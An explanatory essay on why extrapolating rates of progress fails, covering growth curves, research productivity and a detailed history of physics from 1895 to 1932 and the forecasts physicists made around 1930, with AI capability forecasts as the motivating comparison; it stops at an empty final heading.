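# Why extrapolating the pace of scientific progress has failed: early twentieth-century physics, other cases, and AI forecasts

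## What it means to extrapolate a rate of progress

To extrapolate is to predict the future values of a quantity by assuming that its past rate of change will continue. People extrapolate populations, prices and epidemics, but also progress in science and technology, where it is less clear what the quantity is. For example, between 1895 and 1932 physicists discovered the electron, the atomic nucleus and the neutron, and created relativity and quantum mechanics. Many then expected either a finished theory or another revolution within years, and neither came. Several measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do have also risen steeply for years, and forecasters now face the same kind of question about what they can infer from a field's long run of fast progress about its next years.

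### Four meanings of progress

What it means to extrapolate a rate of progress depends partly on what is measured. Progress is easiest to study when engineers can measure performance in fixed units, such as the speed of an aircraft or the cost of a unit of electricity. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three price histories. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. The price of nuclear electricity doubled or tripled over roughly the same decades. The price of coal varied within a factor of about three over 150 years and showed no long-term trend. Even price can be a poor guide to progress when the product itself changes, as with television sets, which have improved greatly.

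Progress can also mean the number of discoveries. Nobody keeps a register of discoveries, so researchers usually count publications instead, which gives a paper that adds almost nothing the same weight as the one that announced the neutron. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four bibliographic databases in *Growth rates of modern science* and found that the accumulated number of publications has grown by 4.10% a year since the beginnings of modern science, doubling every 17.3 years. The rate varied over that time, and a model with five periods of different growth rates fit the data best.

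Only hindsight can settle how important discoveries are, but two studies measured something between the number of papers and their importance. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015) estimated the breadth of topics that papers in physics, astronomy and biomedicine covered. While the volume of publications rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, the breadth grew only by a factor of a few. During the Second World War, the output of physics papers fell fivefold, but the breadth did not shrink. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) used citation networks covering 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents. It defined knowledge as the reduction of uncertainty in such a network, and found that knowledge grew by a roughly constant amount per year while the networks grew exponentially. That result depends heavily on its definition of knowledge.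 Neither study measures what later scientists would call important, but both make it hard to treat an increase in the number of papers as proof that insight is growing too.

The last measure of progress is its practical effects, such as longer lives, bigger harvests and a more productive economy. These can lag far behind the science. The discovery of the neutron in 1932 made nuclear power possible, but the first commercial nuclear plant didn't open until 1956. Practical effects can therefore speed up while the underlying discoveries become rarer, or slow down while discoveries become more frequent. Two people who disagree about whether a field is slowing down may both be right if they are measuring different quantities.

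### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A forecast of any quantity needs an assumption about the shape of its growth. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. At 10% a year, 100 becomes 110, then 121, so the yearly gain keeps increasing. In symbols, f(t) = f(0) × exp(rt), where r is the growth rate. Such a quantity always takes the same time to double. This doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by r.

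Nothing in a finite world can grow like this for ever. The usual model for growth that levels off is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that many authors call a sigmoid:

f(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. The inflection point is t0, when the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is so much larger than the 1 beside it that the formula reduces to roughly K × exp(r(t - t0)), which is exponential growth. At t0 the exponential term equals 1 and the curve is at half its ceiling. After that the term shrinks towards zero and the curve approaches K. The percentage growth rate at any moment is r × (1 - f/K), so it falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached.

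Suppose a quantity has a ceiling of 1,000 units and at first doubles every seven months, so that r is 0.099 a month. The table compares the logistic curve with the exponential curve that matches its early part. The last column shows how long the quantity would take to double if its percentage growth rate at that moment stayed the same.

| Months before the inflection point | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic falls short by | Doubling time at that moment |
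|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51 | 49 | 5% | 7.4 months |
| 20 | 138 | 121 | 12% | 8.0 months |
| 10 | 371 | 271 | 27% | 9.6 months |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 14 months |

The shortfall always equals the share of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. When that share is 5%, the quantity still has a twentyfold rise ahead, and an observer would have to distinguish 49 from 51. That is very hard if single measurements have errors of 10% or 20%. It is harder still in practice, because the observer has no matching exponential to compare with. The observer also doesn't know the true early growth rate, and a slightly lower estimate of it would account for most of the gap.

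Raising the ceiling tenfold, to 10,000, while keeping the early growth the same delays the inflection point by only 23 months. When the lower curve is at 49, the higher one is at 51, so two forecasts with a tenfold difference in their ceilings can differ by only about 4% on the current value.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) showed that S-curves often fit past data well but still predict badly, unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. Data from the growth phase contain little information about what will eventually slow the growth. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that data from the early and middle part of a logistic curve determine its ceiling in principle, but that an extremely wide range of ceilings fits the data.

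Fitted S-curves also tend to level off too soon. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, describes a study that fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data with random noise to tabulate how uncertain each parameter is. It also warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to a rising trend will therefore tend to find a ceiling close by whether or not one exists, so such a fit is weak evidence of a coming slowdown.

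A visible bend in a curve is not conclusive either. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted an epidemic model to Spain's active COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, when the curve had already begun to bend under lockdown. Their 95% range ran from cases flattening to cases still growing exponentially, at a slower rate. The model gave only a 26% probability that the measures then in force would produce a peak. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the process itself may have changed. Such changes are one reason why curves of human activity are hard to extrapolate. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free simulated data, the possible paths still diverged quickly, so policy changes and bad records were not the only sources of uncertainty.

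### How far ahead a trend can carry a forecast

None of this makes extrapolation useless. Over a short enough span the ceiling hardly matters, and the growth rate is much easier to estimate. What one needs is a measure of how fast the forecast decays. Farmer and Lafond supplied one for the cost of technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the average from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the yearly noise, is

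(m - 1)/(m - 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the τ²/m comes from error in the estimated average rate. With a record of five yearly changes, the typical error ten years out is five times the error one year out. Once τ exceeds m, meaning the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, error in the estimated rate contributes more than the new shocks do.

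They tested the method on 53 technologies by placing themselves in each past year and forecasting up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew much as the theory predicted, once they allowed for some persistence in the shocks from one year to the next. Some trends did break, but they judged that the breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting. However, they had started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies those would be. The test therefore supports extrapolating the costs of technologies that went on to improve, but it is weaker evidence about whether a promising technology will be one of them.

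### The rate of progress and what it costs

A trend can also hold steady while the effort behind it balloons. Research input is what a society spends on research: people, money, equipment, computation. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the research input that produces it:

research productivity = growth rate / research input

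If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could sustain a fixed rate of growth indefinitely. In a paper published in 2020, Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption in several industries and found that it failed in nearly all of them. Their best example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That pace, about 35% a year, held for nearly half a century, but by the 2010s sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by about 6.8% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years.

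The pattern was similar for practical effects. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the rising effort, and the slowdown in growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

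These figures depend on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling chip density today adds far more transistors than it did in 1971, so productivity measured as transistors added per researcher would have risen sharply. The economists acknowledge this, and say that in some ways a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But an exponential extrapolation assumes a constant percentage growth rate, so percentages are the relevant measure for forecasting.

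A steady rate sustained by ever more input is therefore a kind of slowdown, even though the curve doesn't show it. Anyone who extrapolates such a curve is also predicting, usually without saying so, that the input will keep growing. If the number of chip researchers had stopped rising, the doubling time would have started to lengthen, though perhaps not as fast as the 6.8% annual decline in research productivity suggests. Bloom and colleagues suspect that the rapid expansion of research itself partly made each further step harder.

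### Two opposite errors

A familiar error is to extrapolate progress past the point where its inputs can keep growing. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made this limit central to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, first published in 1963. The size of science had grown by an estimated five orders of magnitude in three centuries. A review in The New York Review of Books pointed out that if the scientific workforce kept growing at the same pace, the United States would have two scientists for every inhabitant within a century.

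Price concluded that science must grow along a logistic curve. He also thought that growth had already begun to level off, and cited as symptoms the shortage of scientific recruits, the unmanageable literature and the size of government research budgets. More than half a century later, Bornmann and colleagues still considered restricted growth the more plausible hypothesis, because people and money are limited. But Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in a paper that Digital Scholarship excerpted, found that the output of publications was apparently still growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction. Price was right that growth had to end but, at least for publications, he made the opposite error of assuming that the ceiling was near because there had to be one eventually.

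The two errors do not occur equally often. If a trend lasts 20 years, a forecaster who predicts each year that it will continue another year is wrong once, at the end, while one who predicts each year that it is about to stop is wrong 19 times. The first forecaster's record overstates how useful the forecasts are, because they give no warning of the year the trend ends, which may be the year that matters most.

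*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about AI forecasts, recommends Lindy's law to someone who knows nothing about why a trend exists. The rule is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has, because a person who comes upon a process at a random moment has probably not arrived at its very end. Under the rule, a trend that has held for seven years has a 22% chance of breaking within the next two. But the moment is often not random, since people tend to ask about a trend when it has become spectacular or when they already suspect that it is faltering. The starting date can also be doubtful, and the essay concedes that its own date for AI progress is somewhat arbitrary. It offers the rule only as a fallback. An epidemiologist who knows how fast an infection spreads and how many people can still catch it, or a chip maker who knows how many more engineers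 the next doubling will take, can forecast better from that knowledge than from the age of the trend.

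## Physics from 1895 to 1932: what was discovered and why it went so fast

In 1931 Robert Millikan, then the senior figure in American physics, said that the discoveries he had seen since graduating outweighed those of the preceding 200 years in fundamental importance. Weart, who quotes him in *The last fifty years* (1981), thought Millikan's generation was right to see itself at the crest of a wave. Predicting how long such rapid progress would last required knowing what was causing it.

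A generation earlier, the field had looked small and settled. Wróblewski's *Physics in 1900* (2000) puts the number of academic physicists worldwide at 1,083. Most of their papers reported routine measurements in classical physics, the theories of motion, heat, light and electricity that Newton, Maxwell and others had developed since the seventeenth century. Only about 2% concerned X-rays or radioactivity. Albert Michelson had said in 1894 that the future truths of physics would be found in the sixth decimal place of measurements.

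### From X-rays to the nucleus, 1895 to 1911

In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed that a tube carrying an electric discharge gave off rays that passed through black cardboard and flesh. The next year Henri Becquerel found that uranium fogged photographic plates without any outside source of energy, which was the first known case of radioactivity. At first both discoveries were new puzzles rather than explanations, but physicists soon used both kinds of radiation to probe matter.

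In 1897 J.J. Thomson bent the rays inside a discharge tube with electric and magnetic fields and worked out the ratio of charge to mass for the particles in them. The ratio was more than a thousand times larger than that of a hydrogen ion, and it stayed the same whatever gas he used. Thomson concluded that atoms of every kind contain the same very light, negatively charged particle, now called the electron.

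The quantum came out of a problem about heat. Classical theory could not account for the colours of a glowing object. It gave every possible vibration of light the same average energy, and since there is no upper limit to how fast light can vibrate, a warm oven ought to contain infinite energy. In October 1900 Max Planck presented a formula that fitted the measured spectrum. To derive it, he assumed that matter takes up and gives off energy only in packets of a fixed size:

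E = h × frequency

Planck's constant, h, is 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. At high frequencies, a single packet has much more energy than heat typically provides, so the fastest vibrations almost never receive one, and the calculated total energy is no longer infinite.

In *When Bohr got it wrong*, Ball (2025) describes the packets as a mathematical trick at this stage, and few people saw more in them. In 1910 Felix Auerbach published tables of the most important achievements in physics, with 69 entries for 1900. Wróblewski compared these with the 17 entries for 1900 in a list from 1983 and found only seven on both. Auerbach included Planck's formula but not the quantum theory behind it.

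In 1905 Albert Einstein proposed that light itself arrives in these packets, now called photons. If each electron knocked out of a metal has absorbed one photon, that explains why brighter light knocks out more electrons, but only light of a higher frequency gives each electron more energy. In the same year Einstein published special relativity. It assumes that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and that they all measure the same speed of light. It follows that observers in relative motion disagree about lengths and times, and that mass is a form of energy. The theory explained why Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light.

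Physicists had known roughly which parts of their theory were in trouble. In April 1900 Lord Kelvin gave a lecture about two "clouds" over the theory of heat and light. The first was the Earth's motion through the ether, and the second was the classical rule for dividing energy among all possible motions, the same rule that predicted infinite energy in an oven. Kelvin called the first cloud very dense, but he thought he could dispose of the second. As part of his case, he followed a particle through 599 bounces on a triangular billiard table and found that its energy did not divide as the rule required. The first cloud led to relativity and the second to quantum theory, so Kelvin had identified the right problems but badly underestimated how much physicists would have to change to solve them.

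Radioactivity led to the discovery of the nucleus. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, working under Ernest Rutherford in Manchester, fired alpha particles from a radioactive source at thin metal foil, and a very few bounced back. In 1911 Rutherford showed that this meant nearly all of an atom's mass, and all its positive charge, sits in a nucleus at least ten thousand times smaller than the atom. According to classical theory, such an atom could not last, because a circling electron would radiate away its energy and spiral into the nucleus in a tiny fraction of a second.

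### Bohr's atom and the red line of hydrogen

Niels Bohr, a young Dane who had worked with Rutherford, proposed a way out in 1913. It also settled an older puzzle. A gas that carries an electric discharge gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which appear as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. According to Information Philosopher's *Bohr Atom*, Anders Ångström had discovered three of hydrogen's lines in sunlight in 1862 and a fourth in 1871. In 1885 Johann Balmer found, by trial and error, a formula that fitted all four. Johannes Rydberg later rewrote it in the form that Europhysics News (2008) gives:

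1/wavelength = R × (1/a² - 1/b²)

For the four visible lines a is 2, and b is 3, 4, 5 or 6. R is a constant chosen to fit the measurements. Nobody could explain why a formula for the light of a gas should contain whole numbers.

Bohr assumed that the electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, that it gives off no light while it stays in one, and that it emits a single photon when it drops to a lower one. He had no justification for this beyond its results. One way to pick out the permitted orbits is to require that the electron's angular momentum be a whole multiple of h/2π:

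m v r = n h/2π

Here m is the electron's mass, v its speed, r the radius of the orbit and n a whole number. The electric attraction of the nucleus must also be just strong enough to hold the electron in its circle, so m v²/r = k e²/r², where e is the electron's charge and k the constant in the law of electric force. Eliminating v from the two equations gives a radius proportional to n². The electron's total energy is -k e²/2r, so it is proportional to 1/n². With the measured values of the constants it comes to

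E(n) = -13.6 eV / n²

An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The minus sign means that pulling the electron free takes that much energy.

Hydrogen emits its red line when its electron drops from n = 3, at -13.6/9 = -1.51 eV, to n = 2, at -13.6/4 = -3.40 eV. The photon carries away the difference, 1.89 eV. Its frequency is this energy divided by h (Planck's relation), and its wavelength is the speed of light divided by that frequency. The wavelength in nanometres is therefore 1,240 divided by the energy in electronvolts, which gives 656 nm. The other three lines can be calculated the same way.

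| Drop | Photon energy | Calculated wavelength | Measured wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 (red) | 1.89 eV | 656.4 nm | 656.3 nm |
| 4 to 2 (blue-green) | 2.55 eV | 486.2 nm | 486.1 nm |
| 5 to 2 (violet) | 2.86 eV | 434.1 nm | 434.0 nm |
| 6 to 2 (violet) | 3.02 eV | 410.2 nm | 410.2 nm |

Balmer's formula already fitted hydrogen's spectral lines. Bohr's advance was to calculate the formula's constant, R, from the mass and charge of the electron, Planck's constant and the speed of light, all of which physicists had measured in other experiments. Using the values available in 1913, he came within about 6% of the observed figure.

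The theory also worked for cases Bohr had not designed it for. A helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons resembles hydrogen with twice the nuclear charge, which makes every energy level four times deeper. An electron that drops from n = 7 to n = 4 in this atom emits light at about 541 nm. Astronomers had seen this line in the spectrum of a star, and Rydberg had attributed it and its companions to hydrogen. Bohr attributed them to helium, and laboratory tests confirmed this.

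Bohr's contemporaries were slow to accept these ideas. In a 1962 interview with Kuhn, Rosenfeld and colleagues, published as *Niels Bohr*, he recalled that hardly anyone took Rutherford's nucleus seriously until Henry Moseley's X-ray measurements. He also recalled that physicists at Göttingen, a leading centre of mathematical physics, thought his own 1913 paper was wrong by a factor of two, and that Carl Runge, an expert on spectra, regretted that it had contaminated the literature on the subject.

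### General relativity and quantum mechanics, 1915 to 1932

Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. In this theory, matter and energy curve space and time, and people experience the motion of objects through that curved geometry as gravity. It accounted for a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, that Newton's theory had left unexplained. It also had unexpected consequences. Around 1930, theorists connected Edwin Hubble's finding that distant galaxies recede from us with Georges Lemaître's solution of Einstein's equations, in which space expands.

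Meanwhile, quantum theory had stalled. Bohr's rules worked for hydrogen but failed for ordinary helium, which has one more electron. In 1923 Arthur Compton showed that X-rays bounce off electrons as particles would, which made light quanta hard to deny. Bohr disliked light quanta so much that in 1924 he, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average, not in each collision. Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger tested this by checking whether the scattered X-ray and the recoiling electron appear together. By April 1925 they had found that the two coincide to within a millisecond, which refuted the proposal.

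What followed was extraordinarily quick. Gottfried (2010), in *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics*, gives the dates on which journals received the main papers. Werner Heisenberg's arrived on 29 July 1925. He gave up electron orbits, which no one could observe, and worked with whole arrays of numbers, one for each possible jump between two energy levels. Such arrays have an odd property: A times B need not equal B times A. Heisenberg feared this was a flaw, but Max Born and Pascual Jordan made it the basis of the theory in a paper received on 27 September. If q stands for position and p for momentum, their rule is

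q p - p q = i h/2π

where i is the square root of -1. Paul Dirac, a research student at Cambridge whose name Born had never heard, reached the same result independently, and his paper arrived on 7 November. In January 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published a theory that looked entirely different. He treated the electron as a wave, so that the permitted energies arise much as the notes of a string do, because only certain vibrations fit. Physicists soon proved that the two theories were equivalent. Both gave Bohr's hydrogen levels without his arbitrary orbits, and by June 1926 Heisenberg had worked out the main features of the helium spectrum as well.

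In January 1928 Dirac found an equation for the electron that satisfied both quantum mechanics and special relativity. The equation also produced the electron's spin, a built-in rotation that experiments had already revealed, though Dirac said in a 1968 lecture, published as *Methods in Theoretical Physics* (1989), that he had not set out to explain it. Some of the equation's solutions had negative energy, which seemed to make no sense. Dirac first tried to connect them with protons, then proposed in September 1931 that they pointed to an unknown particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. In 1932 Carl Anderson, who was studying cosmic rays in California, photographed the track of such a particle, which became known as the positron.

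In 1932, James Chadwick identified the neutron at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. When alpha particles strike beryllium, it gives off uncharged radiation that can knock protons out of paraffin wax. Chadwick showed that this radiation had to consist of particles about as heavy as the proton. The neutron explained why atoms of the same element can differ in mass, because they have the same number of protons but can have different numbers of neutrons.

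### Why the discoveries came so quickly

Much of the evidence had already been published in tables. Bohr explained the hydrogen lines more than forty years after Ångström measured the fourth. Dirac recalled that by 1925 spectroscopists had accumulated an enormous amount of data, much of it useless, and that Heisenberg's genius lay in picking out what mattered, such as the relative brightness of neighbouring lines. Theorists could check new ideas against existing measurements without waiting for an experiment.

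A stock of data is not enough, however. Balmer's formula was in print for 28 years before anyone could explain it, and Rydberg summarised the known regularities for an international congress in Paris in 1900, but this did not lead anyone to the reason for them. Not every advance depended on unexplained data, because the backlog also included theories that worked separately but contradicted each other. Dirac traced general relativity to the conflict between Newton's law of gravity and special relativity, and he found his own equation by thinking about a similar conflict.

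Experiments were also cheap. *Big physics and small physics* (2020) shows that in 1892 the Cavendish Laboratory, where Thomson would identify the electron five years later, spent about £230 on apparatus, supplies and printing, and took in £1,179 in student fees. Costs had risen by 1931, but the instruments were still small. Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron of that year, which accelerated particles in a spiral, was 11 inches across. Weart notes in Physics Today (2006) that most papers in the main American physics journal at the time still had a single author. Wrong ideas didn't survive long under these conditions. Bohr, Kramers and Slater published one in May 1924, and two physicists with a pair of detectors refuted it within a year.

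This was possible because the energies involved were low. The photons that reveal the outer structure of atoms carry a few electronvolts. Producing X-rays takes tens of thousands, which a laboratory could supply with a high-voltage coil. Breaking into the nucleus takes millions, but radioactive elements naturally emit alpha particles with about five million electronvolts, and both Rutherford and Chadwick relied on them. Anderson's positrons came from cosmic rays, which can have even higher energies. Lawrence's small cyclotron reached about one million electronvolts, so at the end of the period machines were only beginning to approach the energies of natural sources.

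Perhaps the most important cause, at least after 1925, was that physicists had a new method, quantum mechanics, that worked on many old problems. They had been unable to explain atoms with several electrons, the emission of light, chemical bonds and the conduction of electricity in metals with classical physics, but within about six years they had made progress on each using quantum mechanics. In lectures published as *Directions in Physics* (1978), Dirac compared this work to a game in which every little problem solved was worth a paper. It had been easy, he said in a passage reproduced on the web page *quote Dirac*, for "any second-rate physicist to do first-rate work". By the 1970s, he thought, a first-rate physicist struggled to do even second-rate work. In an interview with Peat and Buckley, published as *Paul Adrian Maurice Dirac*, he said this was because the easier fundamental problems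 had all been worked out.

Dirac was recalling his youth about fifty years later, and he disliked the direction theory had since taken, so his contrast may be too sharp. But the record of 1925 and 1926 supports him on the early years. Gottfried lists several results that Dirac and others found independently, including the rule that Born and Jordan found first, the statistics of identical particles, which Enrico Fermi also found, and a general reformulation of the theory, which Jordan also found. When several people reach the same result within weeks, anyone with the method and the training could probably have found it. None of these men was second-rate, though, and Gottfried emphasises their exceptional intellectual power. The duplication also suggests that doubling the number of theorists in 1926 would not have doubled the number of discoveries.

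News of a method spread quickly because the field was so small that even in 1931 a student could read every important article in it. Many of the leading theorists spent time at Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, where, according to an account in Physics Today, they worked on the deepest problems together. Dirac started outside this circle but caught up with it by November 1925, and he needed only the proofs of Heisenberg's first paper, which had reached him at the end of August.

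### The growing number of physicists

Research input rose steeply throughout the period, at least in the United States. Weart estimates that the country had a couple of dozen physicists at best in 1881 and about 3,000 in 1931. If a couple of dozen means 24, the number doubled about every seven years. The starting figure is uncertain. Harry Lustig's history of the American Physical Society reports that up to 75 Americans called themselves physicists in 1878, though few did significant research. Starting from 75, the doubling time is about ten years. Either way, the number of physicists grew much faster than scientific publications as a whole, which Bornmann and colleagues found to double every 17.3 years.

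The growing number of physicists does not explain the speed of discovery well, because the growth and the discoveries match poorly in time and place. In 1900 the United States and Germany each had 195 academic physicists by Wróblewski's count, but biographical dictionaries later included about twice as many of the Germans as of the Americans. Until the summer of 1925 most of the leading work on quantum theory came from a small group in Germany and Copenhagen. The number of American physicists mattered more for experiments, such as those of Compton, Lawrence and Anderson. The total of 3,000 also overstates the effort that went into fundamental physics, since by 1931 about a fifth of the American Physical Society's members worked in industry, which had employed hardly any physicists in 1900.

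Nobody can calculate how research productivity in fundamental physics changed over these years, because there is no comparable worldwide count for 1931. Productivity was certainly high at the start. Between 17% and 18% of the academic physicists of 1900 have entries in the two biographical dictionaries that Wróblewski cites, a share he considers far above that of 2000. Part of the difference must come from the dictionaries, which have limited room for names however large the profession becomes. Even so, about 1,100 physicists, most of them busy with routine measurements, were enough to start both the quantum and the relativity revolutions, and the thousands who joined later built on those first steps.

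## What physicists around 1930 expected next, and what happened

After the advances of 1925 to 1928, some physicists thought that the search for basic laws was almost finished with quantum mechanics. Others expected another upheaval as large as relativity or quantum mechanics to come soon. Neither group was strictly extrapolating, because nobody had a measured trend in fundamental discoveries to extend. Their record is therefore evidence of how well experts judge a fast-moving field, but only indirect evidence of how accurately fitted trends predict.

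Physicists around 1930 could have extended one curve, the number of American physicists, which had grown exponentially for generations. Weart points out that a projection made in 1931 would have given close to 100,000 by the 1980s. The actual number in 1981 was a little over 30,000, because around 1968 it reached the most that society was willing to support. The projection implied a doubling about every ten years, but the actual doubling time over the half-century averaged fifteen.

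### The expectation that physics was nearly complete

In 1929 Dirac wrote that physicists now knew the laws underlying a large part of physics and all of chemistry, and that the remaining difficulty was solving the equations. *Physics, community and the crisis in physical theory* (1995) explains that he was writing just after quantum mechanics had had enormous success explaining how atoms and molecules are built and interact.

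Dirac was very nearly right about chemistry. No one has needed a new basic law to explain a chemical bond. His one mistake was to think that relativity, which matters only for fast particles, made no difference to ordinary chemistry. The inner electrons of heavy atoms are fast. Bohr's model gives gold's innermost electrons a speed of about 79/137, or 58%, of the speed of light, and relativity's effect on gold's energy levels makes the metal yellow. But Dirac had already published the equation that covers such cases.

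Solving the equations turned out to be harder than the statement might suggest. The wave function of N electrons depends on 3N coordinates, three for each electron. Recording it crudely, at ten points along each coordinate, takes 1,000 numbers for hydrogen, a million for helium and 10³⁰ for the ten electrons of a water molecule. Hawking (1994), in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays*, notes that physicists have solved Dirac's equation only for hydrogen and must approximate everything larger. The "large part of physics" in the statement also excluded the nuclear forces, which make the Sun shine, and gravity, which formed it, as Hawking (2002) points out in *Godel and the End of Physics*.

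Max Born is usually credited with a bolder forecast of the same kind, that physics would be over in six months. In a 1980 lecture, Hawking said that Born told this to a group of scientists visiting Göttingen in the late 1920s, shortly after Dirac found his equation for the electron. The proton was the only other elementary particle physicists knew of, and they expected a similar equation to govern it. Hawking, who was born in 1942, gave no source for the story. *The End of Physics?* (White, 2002), a chapter of a Hawking biography, repeats the remark in different words and also cites no source. The attribution seems to rest on Hawking alone, half a century after the event, so it is weak evidence of what Born expected. The expectation about the proton proved wrong in any case. Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932, learned that the nucleus has forces of its own, and later found that protons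 consist of smaller particles.

### Beta decay and the conservation of energy

According to Kragh (2011), in *Microphysics and Cosmophysics in the 1930s*, physicists around 1930 spoke of a "crisis" and of a coming revolution on the scale of the mid-1920s. Much of this talk concerned the nucleus. According to Weart, its problems seemed close to a grand solution, which many hoped would be as surprising as relativity had been. George Gamow, who was drafting a textbook on the subject, drew a skull and crossbones in the margin wherever he discussed what a nucleus is made of.

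The usual assumption was that nuclei contain protons and electrons, since some radioactive nuclei throw electrons out. This process is beta decay, and it turns the nucleus into that of another element. Suppose that the nucleus is at rest beforehand and that only the electron and the remaining nucleus fly apart. They must then have equal and opposite momentum, p, and the energy released is

Q = T(p) + p²/2M

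where T(p) is the kinetic energy of an electron with momentum p, and M is the mass of the remaining nucleus. Q is the same for every nucleus of a given kind, so only one value of p satisfies the equation, and all the electrons should emerge with the same energy. But in 1914, as *Symmetries and their breaking in the fundamental laws of physics* (2020) recounts, Chadwick found a continuous range of energies. In most decays, some of the energy seemed to disappear.

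Nitrogen was another puzzle. To have the right mass and charge, its nucleus would need 14 protons and 7 electrons, 21 particles in all. Each has half a unit of spin, and an odd number of halves cannot add up to a whole number. Yet measurements showed that nitrogen nuclei behave like particles with whole-number spin.

In 1929 Bohr proposed that energy is conserved in beta decay only on average, not in each decay. His similar proposal about X-rays in 1924 had failed, but the nucleus was still poorly understood. *Diagnosing Disagreements* (2019) quotes from the letters he and Dirac exchanged about the idea. Bohr suspected that the beta decay problem was connected with the negative energies in Dirac's equation and with what happens inside stars. Dirac replied that he would rather give up the idea that matter consists of separate atoms and electrons than the conservation of energy.

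Wolfgang Pauli also objected, and asked Bohr whether he intended to "mistreat the poor energy law further". *Wolfgang Pauli 1900 to 1930* (2010) gives two of his reasons. Electric charge is conserved in beta decay, and he did not see why charge should be more fundamental than energy. He also argued that, because energy has mass, a failure of conservation would change the weight of a box full of decaying material.

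On 4 December 1930 Pauli sent a letter to a physics conference in Tübingen. According to the version in *2004 TASI Lectures on Neutrino Physics*, he addressed it to "Dear Radioactive Ladies and Gentlemen" and offered what he called a desperate way out. He suggested that each decay also releases a light particle with no charge, which nobody had noticed because it hardly interacts with matter. The equation for Q then has a third term, so p can take many values. In an example from *Construction and Analysis of a Many-Body Neutrino model* (2009), the electron and the new particle always share 1.16 million electronvolts, so if the electron leaves with 0.40 million, the new particle has 0.76 million. Pauli supposed that the particle sits inside the nucleus and has half a unit of spin, so seven of them would bring nitrogen's total to 28 and solve that puzzle too.

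Pauli did not publish the idea for several years, and he doubted that anyone would ever observe the particle. According to *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A* (2018), the audience was sceptical when he presented it in Pasadena in June 1931, but Fermi took to it immediately when the two discussed it in Rome that October.

Chadwick's neutron of 1932 was far too heavy to be Pauli's particle, which physicists renamed the neutrino, but the neutron explained nitrogen better. Seven protons and seven neutrons make 14 particles, an even number, with no electrons in the nucleus. In Fermi's 1934 theory, a neutron turns into a proton and creates an electron and a neutrino, much as an atom creates a photon when it emits light. The theory kept conservation of energy and used ordinary quantum mechanics. Fermi could also calculate how many electrons should emerge at each energy, and he showed how the top end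 of that range depends on the neutrino's mass.

There was still reason to call the neutrino a convenient fiction. The first estimate of how often a neutrino would hit a nucleus, made that same year, was so low that an average neutrino could cross more than a hundred light years of water without hitting anything (*Supernova Model Discrimination with Hyper-Kamiokande*, 2020). Bohr accepted the particle by 1936, after better evidence for energy conservation had emerged. Physicists first detected neutrinos directly in 1956, using a nuclear reactor as the source.

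Pauli's choice was harder to make at the time than it looks in hindsight. *Bohr's first theories of the atom* (Heilbron, 1985) compares earlier cases in which a good theory seemed to fail. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but there was no such planet, and Mercury's motion was not explained until general relativity. Pauli's neutrino, like Neptune, was an unseen object that turned out to exist. Bohr's great strength was finding and exploiting the failures of a theory, and this had worked very well up to 1925. In the 1930s, Heilbron writes, the same habit led Bohr to see a revolution where slight changes to quantum theory were enough.

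### Einstein's field theory and the infinite electron

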